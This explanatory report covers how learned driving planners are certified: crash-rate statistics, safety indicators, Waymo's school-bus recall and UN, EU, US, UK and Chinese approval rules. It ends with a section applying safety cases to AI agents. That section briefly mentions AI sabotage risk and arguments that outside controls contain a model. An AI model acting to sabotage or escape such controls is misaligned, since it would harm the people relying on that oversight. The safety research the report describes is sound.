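The data on human drivers also leave out many crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo cannot yet adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

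The comparison covers only crashes in which something touches a Waymo vehicle that is moving or stopped, but not legally parked. If a taxi swerves and makes two other cars collide, the crash doesn't count unless one of them also hits the taxi. The comparison also leaves out incidents without a collision, such as when stranded taxis delayed an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut.

### Deaths, new cities and small fleets

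Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, so at most about three of the crashes in the comparison were fatal. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the same distance. The national rate is also a poor benchmark, because it includes freeways and country roads. The large fall in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, but the developer would have to justify that inference.

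There is even less evidence in a new city. In Atlanta, Waymo has driven 8.6 million miles without a serious-injury crash, while human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of the same record. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could be as high as 0.35 serious-injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.22 for human drivers. Differences show up sooner in less severe crashes. Waymo had about 7 injury crashes in Atlanta, compared with the 56 predicted by the human benchmark.

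The company can also use its results from other cities, but it must show that the new city is similar enough. Insurers use "credibility" methods for this kind of problem, which give local data more weight as more of it accumulates. These methods work poorly for a danger that exists only in the new city, such as snow in a fleet's first northern winter.

A developer whose vehicles have driven one million miles without a serious-injury crash can only show that its rate of such crashes is below 3 per million miles, about 14 times the human benchmark. It cannot use Waymo's record as evidence, because its planner and sensors are different. If a company doesn't publish its mileage, outsiders cannot calculate its crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead. This comparison can show that rear-end crashes make up an unusually large share of a fleet's crashes,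 but not whether the fleet crashes more or less often than human drivers.

### Safety performance indicators

Crashes and injuries are lagging indicators, because they are measured after harm has happened. Leading indicators are events that precede harm, such as near misses. TRL, a British transport research organisation, recommends using both, since crash statistics alone are not enough to monitor automated vehicles. A safety performance indicator (SPI) can be either kind, but it must have a threshold that connects it to a claim in the safety case.

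Leading indicators can reveal a problem after far fewer miles. Under claim G2.2, the value network may rank a fast pass first beside one van in 60. Suppose the developer checks 1,000 passes and investigates if the network has done this more than 26 times. The chance of a false alarm is about 1% if the true share is one in 60, and the chance of detecting a doubling to one in 30 is almost 90%. Testing the collision claim directly would take 60 million passes. But the indicator tests only the ranking, so any conclusion about collisions still depends on the simulated collision rates.

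In October 2026, the European Commission presented an analysis of possible SPIs to a United Nations working group. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the analysis used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study that recorded ordinary people's driving. Its measures included distance headway, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead, and time to collision, which is that gap divided by the closing speed. A taxi 15 metres behind a car and closing at 3 m/s has a time to collision of 5 seconds.

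Distance headway distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve (AUROC) of 0.883, so it would rank a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision had an AUROC of 0.832. These results are useful evidence that simple measures contain information about danger, but weaker evidence that they give a timely warning, because a car about to hit something is bound to be close to it.

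The score also doesn't show how many false alarms a threshold would cause. If the measurements for crashes and ordinary driving follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary driving would catch only about half of the crashes. Nearly all the alarms would be false, because ordinary driving is far more common. The data also come from human drivers, whereas an automated vehicle could do well on headway by always keeping a long gap and still pass vans too fast.

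Neither measure would help with the hidden pedestrian, because both apply only to objects the sensors have detected. A better SPI for the van is the share of passes in which the taxi could not have stopped for a person at the edge of its view. The developer can calculate this from the log of every pass, including those where nobody stepped out.

Hard braking is another candidate, and *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) studies it as an indicator of crash risk on stretches of road. For a robotaxi, hard braking may mean a near miss or a false alarm by the checker. A developer who rewards the planner for braking less could lower the count of hard-braking events while making the taxi more dangerous. The count therefore needs to be paired with another measure, such as the smallest distance to a pedestrian during each event.

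### Which evidence survives retraining

If a safety performance indicator (SPI) crosses its threshold, the developer will probably retrain the planner. Training examples meant to correct its behaviour beside vans can change its driving anywhere, because the network also uses the adjusted weights for buses, cyclists and junctions. A programmer who changes a hand-written rule about vans, by contrast, can trace which other parts of the program use it.

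The table shows what happens to the evidence for the parked-van argument when the developer retrains only the value network.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Candidate lists (G2.1) and collision estimates (G2.3) | Still valid if the policy and safety networks have their own weights and inputs, and none of these changed |
| Rankings of fast and slow passes (G2.2) | Must be repeated |
| Inspection of the checker's rule (G2.4) | Still valid |
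| Tests of the fallback (G2.5) | Valid for the speeds and positions tested, but the new planner may trigger it in others |
| How often pedestrians step out (G2.6) | Valid unless the new driving style changes what pedestrians do |
| Simulated collision rates of 4% and 40% | Must be repeated with the whole planner |
| Crash record on public roads | Describes the old planner |

In an end-to-end system whose policy, value and safety roles share weights, the developer would have to repeat the tests for all three.

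### Releasing a retrained planner

Suppose the developer retrains the value network to correct its rankings beside vans with open rear doors. Engineers first run the old and new planners through the same regression scenarios, which test whether things that used to work still do. They should compare the results scenario by scenario, because the new planner can collide less often overall and still fail where the old one succeeded. For example, the old planner might collide in 100 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one in 90, but the old planner might have handled 60 of those 90 safely. Engineers should explain every new failure, then test the new planner on scenarios its developers haven't seen.

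The next step is shadow running, in which the new planner produces plans in vehicles on the road while the old planner still drives. Engineers look at the moments when the two disagree. This exposes the new planner to real streets without putting anyone at risk. But shadow running is an open-loop test, so, like replaying a recording, it can fail to reveal that a planner merely copies the vehicle's recent speed.

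The developer then installs the new version in a small part of the fleet. With a fleet the size of Waymo's, 1% of the vehicles would drive about 40,000 miles a week. Human drivers would have about 0.15 injury crashes over that distance, so a week without a crash is almost no evidence that the new version is safe. But if those vehicles passed two vans per mile and one van in 80 had an open door, they would pass about 1,000 open-door vans that week, enough for the SPI to reveal a doubling of fast passes beside them. The developer should set the thresholds for expanding, pausing or reversing the rollout before it starts, and keep the old version ready to reinstall.

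The safety case has to describe the planner currently in use. After an update, the developer records which evidence still applies, replaces the rest and weakens any claim the evidence no longer supports. Some updates also need an authority's approval.

### Pooling miles across software versions

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software. The company defends combining them, saying that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each, that recent miles already make up most of the total, and that safety researchers often group versions of a technology. Studies of automatic emergency braking, for example, combine several manufacturers' systems.

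A crash rate pooled across software releases can hide a bad release. Suppose the newest version had driven 16 million of the 271.3 million miles and had serious-injury crashes as often as human drivers do. It would have about 3.4 such crashes on average, raising the total from about 3 to about 6. The published reduction would fall only from 95% to 89%, even though the version now on the road would be no safer than a human driver.

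If the mileage count restarts with each new version, the rule of three gives the number of miles that version must drive. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a new version needs about 14 million miles without one to show that it is no worse. At 4 million miles a week, that takes three and a half weeks. If the company releases software more often than that, no version will accumulate enough miles for this test.

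Miles pooled across software versions are better evidence about the process that approves releases than about any single release. If dozens of versions have passed the same tests and driven safely, the next one to pass them will probably be safe too. Waymo uses its road record partly to check its method for deciding when software is ready. The inference is weaker when a release differs greatly from earlier ones, for example because it has new sensors or a new kind of network.

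### Waymo's school-bus recall

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo vehicles began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. Waymo described the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The vehicle's planner had a feature to keep it from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the planner sometimes determined that a vehicle waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus and should move. The feature had not caused this behaviour in earlier releases, so an engineer who reviewed only the changed prediction method could have missed the problem.

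| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the release across much of its fleet |
| 22 September | First known event: a vehicle slows to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus, then proceeds too early |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
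| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo vehicle passes a stopped school bus in Austin |
| November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo found the first event through its own monitoring, and its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. NHTSA learned of the problem from the media. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a vehicle in Atlanta that stopped, then drove around the front of a bus and past its stop arm while students were getting off. The fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, so it covered roughly 16 million miles between the first known event and the end of the rollout.

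Waymo reported 12 citations related to illegally passing school buses and no collisions, so the behaviour had no effect on the crash comparison. When the company announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That figure doesn't address the fault, because it averages over all driving, of which school-bus encounters are a tiny part. A safety performance indicator (SPI) that counted early departures per school-bus encounter would have shown the change.

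Shadow running could also have worked well. While the old software waited at a bus, the new software would sometimes have proposed driving on from the same position. If the test included enough buses, this disagreement would have been visible before the new version controlled any vehicle.

The fix stopped the software from prioritizing moving out of the way over staying stopped. The evidence on whether it worked is mixed. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported that Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and complained that five came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo described software updates. Some of those five may have involved vehicles that did not yet have the fix, because the rollout took until 17 November.

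That explanation cannot account for the January event. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the vehicle stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software fix concerned the vehicle's own decision to move, so it could not prevent a remote assistant's mistake. A safety case that the vehicle will stay stopped needs claims about both the remote assistants and the planner.

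Most of the incidents that NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This shows that the problem continued, but the fix may still have lowered the rate of incidents per mile, because the fleet may have driven much further after the fix than before it. For example, if NHTSA's count covered 18 million miles before the fix and 90 million after it, and 60% of the incidents came afterwards, the rate would have fallen by 70%.

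Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reported that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is also weak evidence, since a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and acts on it. The number of school-bus encounters and the share in which the vehicle left early would be much more informative. If no vehicle left early in 3,000 consecutive encounters, Waymo could be 95% confident that the share was below one in 1,000.

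Other faults have led to restrictions on where the vehicles drive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones at speed because they failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo limited freeway driving while it developed a fix. Narrowing the ODD removes the claim that the developer can no longer support and does not affect the evidence for city streets.

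In November 2026, Waymo issued two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that vehicles had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. An SPI limited to school buses would miss the police signal fault, although with both buses and police the vehicle stops correctly and then leaves too soon. The developer could instead count every time a taxi leaves before the signal or person that stopped it has released it, with separate totals for buses and police officers.

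## How approval authorities assess a learned planner

US regulators learned of Waymo's school-bus fault after the software was on the road. Under type approval, which Europe and Japan use, an authority examines documents, audits and tests before a manufacturer may sell a vehicle type. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body, voted for UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, which both set rules for automated driving systems.

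### One set of requirements, two legal forms

Regulation No. 185 and the GTR share a technical foundation and cover systems at Level 3 and above, but they differ in legal effect, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The GTR falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada, and is a template for national rules. Members are expected to start the process of adopting some or all of it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that decides it can't do so tells WP.29 why in writing.

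After the June vote, the United Nations (2026) still called Regulation No. 185 a draft in a notice dated 30 July. It will count as adopted and enter into force the same day unless more than one-fifth of the agreement's members object within six months. That period ends in late January 2027.

### What the authority examines

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the new rules, unlike most vehicle regulations, rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). An authority assessing the robotaxi therefore has to judge the developer's argument about parked vans rather than rely on one prescribed test with a van and a dummy.

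The safety management system is the set of processes a company uses to keep its vehicles safe. UN News (2026) reports that it must be audited and must cover the whole life of the driving system. For the company's safety policy, the audit guidance that accompanies the rules lists principles and objectives, recognition of the risks of the work, the organisational structure and ways of engaging staff in a safety culture (GlobalAutoRegs). In the taxi's case, an auditor could ask who may release a retrained value network and whether that person can overrule a safety engineer. The answers are evidence about the company and only indirectly about the planner, because a well-run company can still release a bad set of weights.

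The safety case covers the driving system itself. Under Regulation No. 185, the approval authority reviews the safety case's claims, arguments and evidence. Under the GTR, a designated assessor may do this, depending on the country. For claim G2, the reviewer would want to know where the limit of one collision in 20 million passes came from, and whether anyone had checked the value network separately for passes beside vans with open doors.

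Manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and show that their simulators are credible. Regulators audit the choice of scenarios and may run their own confirmatory tests, but these are a poor way to measure a collision rate. Suppose an authority makes a dummy step out in front of the taxi 20 times, under the same conditions as the developer's simulations. A planner that just meets the 5% limit has only a 36% chance of avoiding the dummy every time. A planner that passes one van in ten too fast would hit 7.6% of the pedestrians, but still has a 21% chance of avoiding the dummy in all 20 tests.

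The authority would learn more by recording the taxi's speed as it passes 200 ordinary vans. The acceptable planner would pass about six of them fast, and the dangerous one about 20. Confirmatory tests are therefore most useful for checking the claims that a collision rate depends on.

After approval, manufacturers must report to the authorities. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes three levels of reporting in the draft GTR: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. The draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds thresholds for what counts as critical.

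The guidance group discussed vehicles that fail to reach a safe state in the way the safety case describes, but postponed the question of a vehicle whose chosen stopping place contributes to a collision. The guidance therefore might not cover a taxi that follows its safety case but stops in a dangerous place. The United Kingdom has also found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. An authority could interpret a requirement that has no assessment provision strictly, or hardly check it.

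### The competent and careful driver

Under the rules, an ADS must be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The guidance treats this driver as a general concept for comparison. GlobalAutoRegs reports that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply it, allowing for national differences. They may use a reference driver, a standard of behaviour or a combination, and the guidance does not favour any of these options.

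The choice of reference driver can decide whether the taxi passes the assessment. As before, suppose the taxi hits 4% of the pedestrians who step out if it drives past slowly and 40% if it drives past fast. If the reference driver would hit 6%, the planner may choose the fast speed beside one van in 18, compared with one in 36 under the earlier limit of 5%. If the reference driver would hit only 3%, the taxi fails even if its networks rank every manoeuvre correctly, and the developer has to lower the passing speed or improve the brakes.

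A behavioural standard could avoid the dispute over percentages. For example, it could require the taxi to approach any vehicle that blocks the view at a speed from which it can stop for a person who walks out. But the developer would still have to choose what walking speed to assume.

Consumer Reports accepts comparison with a human driver as a general concept but considers it insufficient without objective criteria, because manufacturers need to know what they are certifying and regulators need something to check. The criticism is fair, but the drafters' flexibility is also useful, because every developer could optimise for a single prescribed driver model. To keep some of that flexibility without letting developers pick a comparator that favours them, an authority can require each developer to choose one before seeing the results, then repeat the analysis with a second.

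The guidance introduces no new obligations. WP.29 received the finished text in November 2026, and the drafters planned for its adoption in March 2027, so the regulation may take effect about two months before the guidance becomes its official interpretation.

### Where AI appears in the UN rules

NHTSA's outline of the draft GTR lists six groups of provisions: driving performance, interaction with users, the manufacturer's management system, test environments, the safety case, and monitoring after deployment. None is specific to AI, so the same groups apply to a planner with a neural value network and to one with a hand-written formula.

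During drafting, in December 2025, CLEPA and OICA, which represent vehicle suppliers and manufacturers, submitted a clarification of a "statement on use of artificial intelligence", according to the document title listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025). The subject has since moved to the second phase of the work. The task list for that phase includes end-to-end AI systems, and its terms of reference require any new proposal to be performance-based and technology-neutral. GlobalAutoRegs gives target dates of January 2028 for intermediate drafts and January 2029 for final drafts, so binding UN requirements for neural planners are unlikely to come soon.

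In 2024, the working party on automated vehicles changed the title of its AI text from "resolution" to "guidance document" because the text was not mature enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada and the European Commission valued the text but saw no need to endorse it.

### The UN group's catalogue of AI risks

A separate UN group on AI is preparing a reference document for regulated safety systems. Its April 2026 catalogue listed 23 risks across five stages: specification, model design and training, data, verification and validation, and monitoring in use. GlobalAutoRegs mentions black-box behaviour, data poisoning (tampering with training data), insufficient test coverage and concept drift (changes in the world after training). The catalogue also lists standards that might help with each risk, including ISO/PAS 8800.

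Most of the taxi's problems fit into this catalogue. A reward with no term for hidden pedestrians is a specification risk. A value network that nobody tested with fifty fast candidates has insufficient test coverage. The catalogue gives reviewers a useful list of questions, but it has no thresholds, so two authorities could ask the same question about test coverage and accept very different answers.

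The United Kingdom proposed adding organisational risks, such as too little independence between a network's developers and its verifiers. By June, the group's text had a section on risks to the whole system, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* lists seven such risks, including poor traceability and "process drift". These additions matter because the strength of the evidence for a planner can depend on who ran the tests.

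### Japan's proposal on end-to-end systems

In October 2026, Japan asked the UN group on automated driving to look specifically at end-to-end systems. Japan sees benefits in their flexible response to traffic and their lower dependence on detailed maps, which makes deployment cheaper. It is concerned that outsiders can see little of how these systems decide, that their behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident.

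Reproducibility is the easiest of these to turn into a requirement. Suppose the taxi's generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise. After a collision beside a van, investigators who feed the recorded camera images into the same model may get a different trajectory. To reproduce the original decision, they need the exact weights, the sensor inputs, the vehicle's recent motion and the random numbers used in that planning cycle. A rule could require the vehicle to store all of these for the seconds before a crash.

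Finding the cause is harder, because a perfect replay shows that the planner chose the fast pass but not why. Investigators could rerun the model with the van removed, but only if the manufacturer gives them a working copy.

Japan has not proposed any requirements yet. It suggests first identifying the issues, then discussing whether end-to-end systems need their own provisions, and only then amending the text. The first meeting of the group's second phase is due to open in The Hague on 7 December 2026.

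### The Dutch AI management system

In the same month, the Netherlands presented a different proposal to the UN's AI group, for an AI management system that would sit alongside the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover how a company handles data, model development, verification, changes and monitoring. Authorities would then not need to run separate AI tests for each product or grant a new approval each time a model is updated.

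That last point is the most contentious for a learned planner. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a UN description of AI in vehicles, networks in regulated safety systems do not learn while in service, and retraining creates a new version that must be validated, verified and assessed again. The two positions conflict if the authority has to do the reassessment, but not if the manufacturer may do it itself under an audited process.

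Waymo's school-bus fault shows the limits of both auditing a company's release process and approving each software update. Waymo had an elaborate release process and still released the faulty software, so an audit of that process would not necessarily have stopped it. But requiring approval for each update could have delayed the fix, which Waymo began installing six days after deciding to issue it. If an authority had taken eight weeks to approve the fix, a fleet driving 2 million miles a week would have covered another 16 million miles with the fault, unless Waymo had withdrawn the vehicles or reinstated the old software.

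A workable rule would separate urgent restrictions from new abilities. The manufacturer could immediately install a change that makes the taxi wait longer at school buses, and report it. The authority would have to assess a planner with a new kind of network, or one meant for new roads, before it was installed. For routine retraining, which falls between the two, the authority could require the planner to pass scenarios that the developer has never seen. Such a rule would belong with the thresholds for system updates in the second-phase task list.

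### The European Union

Before the UN vote, the EU had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles in the European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426. The consolidated version of 24 March 2026 includes the changes made by Regulation 2026/481. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN regulation to its approval framework.

The EU began with small-series approval, which its general type-approval law limits to 1,500 vehicles a year for each type of passenger car. The limit restricts how much harm an unsafe planner can do, but a fleet that size can still drive many miles. If 1,500 taxis each drove 150 miles a day and passed two parked vans per mile, they would pass about 164 million vans a year. A fleet that met the criterion could collect the 60 million collision-free passes needed as evidence in about four and a half months. If the fleet were twice as dangerous as human drivers,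 it would hit about 33 pedestrians in the year.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 affects vehicles mostly indirectly. It imposes duties on "high-risk" AI, including AI used as a safety component of certain products, but exempts vehicles from most of these duties because they already have their own approval law. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Those requirements cover risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

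The taxi's developer therefore doesn't need a second certificate under the AI Act for its value network. But the Commission has a legal reason to add training-data requirements to vehicle approval, even if the UN rules remain neutral. The requirement for human oversight will need some interpretation, because a robotaxi has no driver, and a remote assistant who answers questions may have only seconds of video to judge from.

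### The United States

The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates defects and noncompliance afterwards. Inside Global Tech found no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that NHTSA published 14 rules in June to remove obsolete text from the standards, as part of a deregulatory effort in which commenters also identified requirements for manual controls as a possible obstacle to automated vehicles. A 2021 order requires companies to report certain crashes, and NHTSA sought comments on extending the reporting with changes in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (2026). On 31 July 2026, the agency opened a docket for new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote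 assistance and behaviour after a crash. Comments are due to close a year later. California goes further than the federal government. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for testing and deployment, a second agency regulates passenger services, and since July 2026 police have been able to issue notices when a driverless vehicle breaks traffic law.

Consumer Reports warns that if NHTSA adopts safety cases without independent assessment, they could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also wants companies to report their mileage. Both points apply especially to learned planners, because an outsider can learn very little from their weights.

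### The United Kingdom

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorisation step to ordinary vehicle approval. The government must publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", or to improve road safety overall. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The Act also makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold it, and a named senior person can be liable. This gives developers a stronger incentive to disclose weaknesses in a safety case than a template with a column for counterarguments does. A developer that knew its value network preferred fast passes beside vans with open doors would take a legal risk by leaving that out. The main parts of the system depend on secondary legislation, and the government planned to have it working in the second half of 2027.

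### China

On 30 July 2026, China published GB 44721:2026, a mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft GTR but add more detailed provisions. For example, if the driver of a Level 3 vehicle fails to take over, the vehicle must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. This fallback rule is easier to test than a general duty to reduce risk, but a detailed rule can prescribe the wrong action in an unusual case. Cruise's taxi was trying to clear the lane when it dragged a pedestrian, so a usually sensible manoeuvre needs an exception for when a person is under the vehicle.

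### The Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised system

The most prominent European decision about a learned planner is the approval of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) by the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW. A vote on accepting the system across the EU is pending. Regulation No. 185 doesn't apply because the system is driver assistance and, despite its name, requires a driver who watches the road. Under the UN rules on driver control assistance, published on EUR-Lex, drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control". The RDW's approval therefore isn't a finding that Tesla's planner can drive safely by itself.

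EU law lets manufacturers seek approval for technologies that existing rules do not allow. The manufacturer must explain the conflict with the rules, describe the effects on safety, and submit test results showing that the vehicle is at least as safe as the rules require. A national authority can then grant a provisional approval that is valid in its own territory, and other countries may accept it. An EU-wide authorisation needs a qualified majority, meaning at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU population.

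By granting the approval, the RDW accepted that Tesla's evidence was good enough for a system with a supervising driver. The legal test is public, but approval files are normally confidential, so outside researchers cannot repeat the tests or see which failures the authority considered acceptable.

Tesla cites its own crash statistics, in which drivers using the system travel several times further between serious collisions than the average American driver. The comparison is flawed because Teslas are newer than the average car, drivers may use the system more on easy roads, and a human prevents some of the crashes the planner would have caused. The figures measure the driver and the system together, which is appropriate for approving driver assistance, but they don't show much about the planner alone.

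The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit organisation, has long warned that drivers rely too much on assistance systems. Such reliance can be dangerous even with a good planner. If a planner makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver fails to correct one mistake in 1,000, the car crashes once in a million miles. If an update then cuts mistakes tenfold, to one in 10,000 miles, but the driver pays less attention and misses one in 50, the crash rate doubles to one in 500,000 miles.

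Tests with professional drivers would miss this effect, because it develops as ordinary owners get used to the system. The most useful evidence for the EU vote would be how quickly owners respond to its mistakes after several months of use, and crash rates by road type. If Tesla has supplied such data, publishing it would answer much of ETSC's objection.

In October 2026, ETSC also joined Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway in proposing changes to the UN rules on how an automated system hands control back to a person. Warnings would grow stronger if the person did not respond, and the vehicle would give up control gradually. If the person still wasn't ready when the available time ran out, the vehicle would carry out its own fallback. The Dutch participation suggests that a country can approve Tesla's system and still worry about human attention.

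### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

Technology-neutral rules, such as a requirement to protect hidden pedestrians, will still make sense when today's network designs are obsolete. They also give developers no reason to choose a planner because its technology attracts less scrutiny.

Rules for AI, however, need a definition of AI, and the UN group has considered two different ones. An April 2026 draft covered "connectionist systems", meaning neural networks, trained by machine learning. The manufacturers' and suppliers' associations described AI as a field that creates systems capable of tasks requiring human intelligence. The first definition would exclude a planner that uses a simple formula with weights fitted to driving data, even though those weights could have the same bias towards fast passes. The second could include the taxi's hand-written checker.

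Neutral rules leave a lot to each authority's judgment, and under the 1958 agreement an approval from one country is valid in others. Suppose ten authorities each have a 10% chance of accepting a flawed safety case, independently of one another. A manufacturer that applied to each in turn would have a 65% chance of finding one that accepted it. A shared record of refusals and common minimum requirements for evidence would help. In September 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles set up a workshop to encourage uniform practice, but the workshop can only recommend changes.

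A sensible compromise is to keep the behavioural requirements technology-neutral and require additional evidence for any component whose behaviour comes from training data, whatever the component is called.

| Problem | What the neutral rules provide | Additional evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| The planner slows only because it was already driving slowly | An audit of scenario coverage | Paired tests that change only the van or only the speed history |
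| The value network favours overrated candidates | Review of the safety case | Results for the trajectories the whole planner selects |
| Retraining changes behaviour on unrelated roads | A duty to keep safety claims valid | Tests of each new set of weights on unseen scenarios |
| Investigators cannot repeat a decision | Reports of serious events | Stored inputs, weights and random numbers |

None of these duties specifies a type of network or a minimum accuracy. They would add work for developers, and authorities would need staff who can judge the results. The international motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), called the new UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not "the definitive validation of this technology". Until the second phase produces amendments, an authority can ask for most of this evidence when it reviews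 a safety case, but a manufacturer that finds the request too demanding may be able to apply to another authority.

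## What the methods offer for certifying general-purpose AI agents

A general-purpose AI agent is a language model that can use tools. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the steps, such as searching the web, running programs, editing files or sending messages. Like a vehicle planner, it picks an action, observes the result, then picks the next. But it can do almost anything a person can do at a computer, rather than choosing among paths along a road. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that agents are rapidly becoming more common and generally lack standardised safety practices.

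### Safety cases for advanced AI

Two proposals from 2024 applied safety cases to the most capable, or "frontier", AI models. Clymer and colleagues focused on catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Under their proposal, a developer could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy, or that other credible AI systems have assessed it as safe. Buhl and colleagues covered a wider range of harms, such as help with making weapons. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, then started a research programme on safety cases and published templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks.

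The argument that a system is unable to cause harm is strong as long as it remains true, like the claim that a vehicle cannot exceed 30 km/h. It can seldom be made for a working agent, because repairing software takes largely the same skills as sabotaging it.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that this literature uses the term "safety case" without adopting much of the method. Developers train a model, test it, and argue that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. In aerospace, the argument rests mainly on design decisions that engineers made to reduce risk, and testing is only one step. They also criticise an AISI template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The parked-van case would have the same gap if its author listed simulation results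 under G2 without explaining why they apply to real streets.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides templates for claims, arguments and evidence, and explains why the classical approach is not enough for AI. Developers discover a model's abilities after training, often have no correct answers to test it against, and may depend on a supplier who changes the model without notice. Learned planners share the first two problems, but a taxi company usually trains its own planner and knows when the planner changes.

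AI companies have begun to publish similar arguments. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* argues that the company's models of summer 2025 did not pose a significant risk of sabotage, which it defines as autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Developers who sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider the risks of their most capable models acceptable, and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. These documents concern a model in general, so a company that wants an agent to pay its bills still needs a safety case for that use.

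### An agent that edits code and pays invoices

Suppose a company lets an agent edit its software and pay its suppliers. In this example, whose figures are invented, the agent handles 2,000 invoices and 500 code changes a month. Human staff cause an irreversible loss about once in 5,000 tasks, and the company wants the agent to do so less than half as often. The top claim is therefore that, within its boundary, the agent causes an irreversible loss in fewer than one task in 10,000.

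An agent's boundary, the counterpart of a taxi's ODD, has to be defined by the tasks it may accept, the tools it may use and the permissions that come with those tools. For example, the company might allow the agent to edit twelve named code repositories and to pay suppliers whose bank details have been on file for at least 30 days, up to €5,000 per payment and €20,000 a day.

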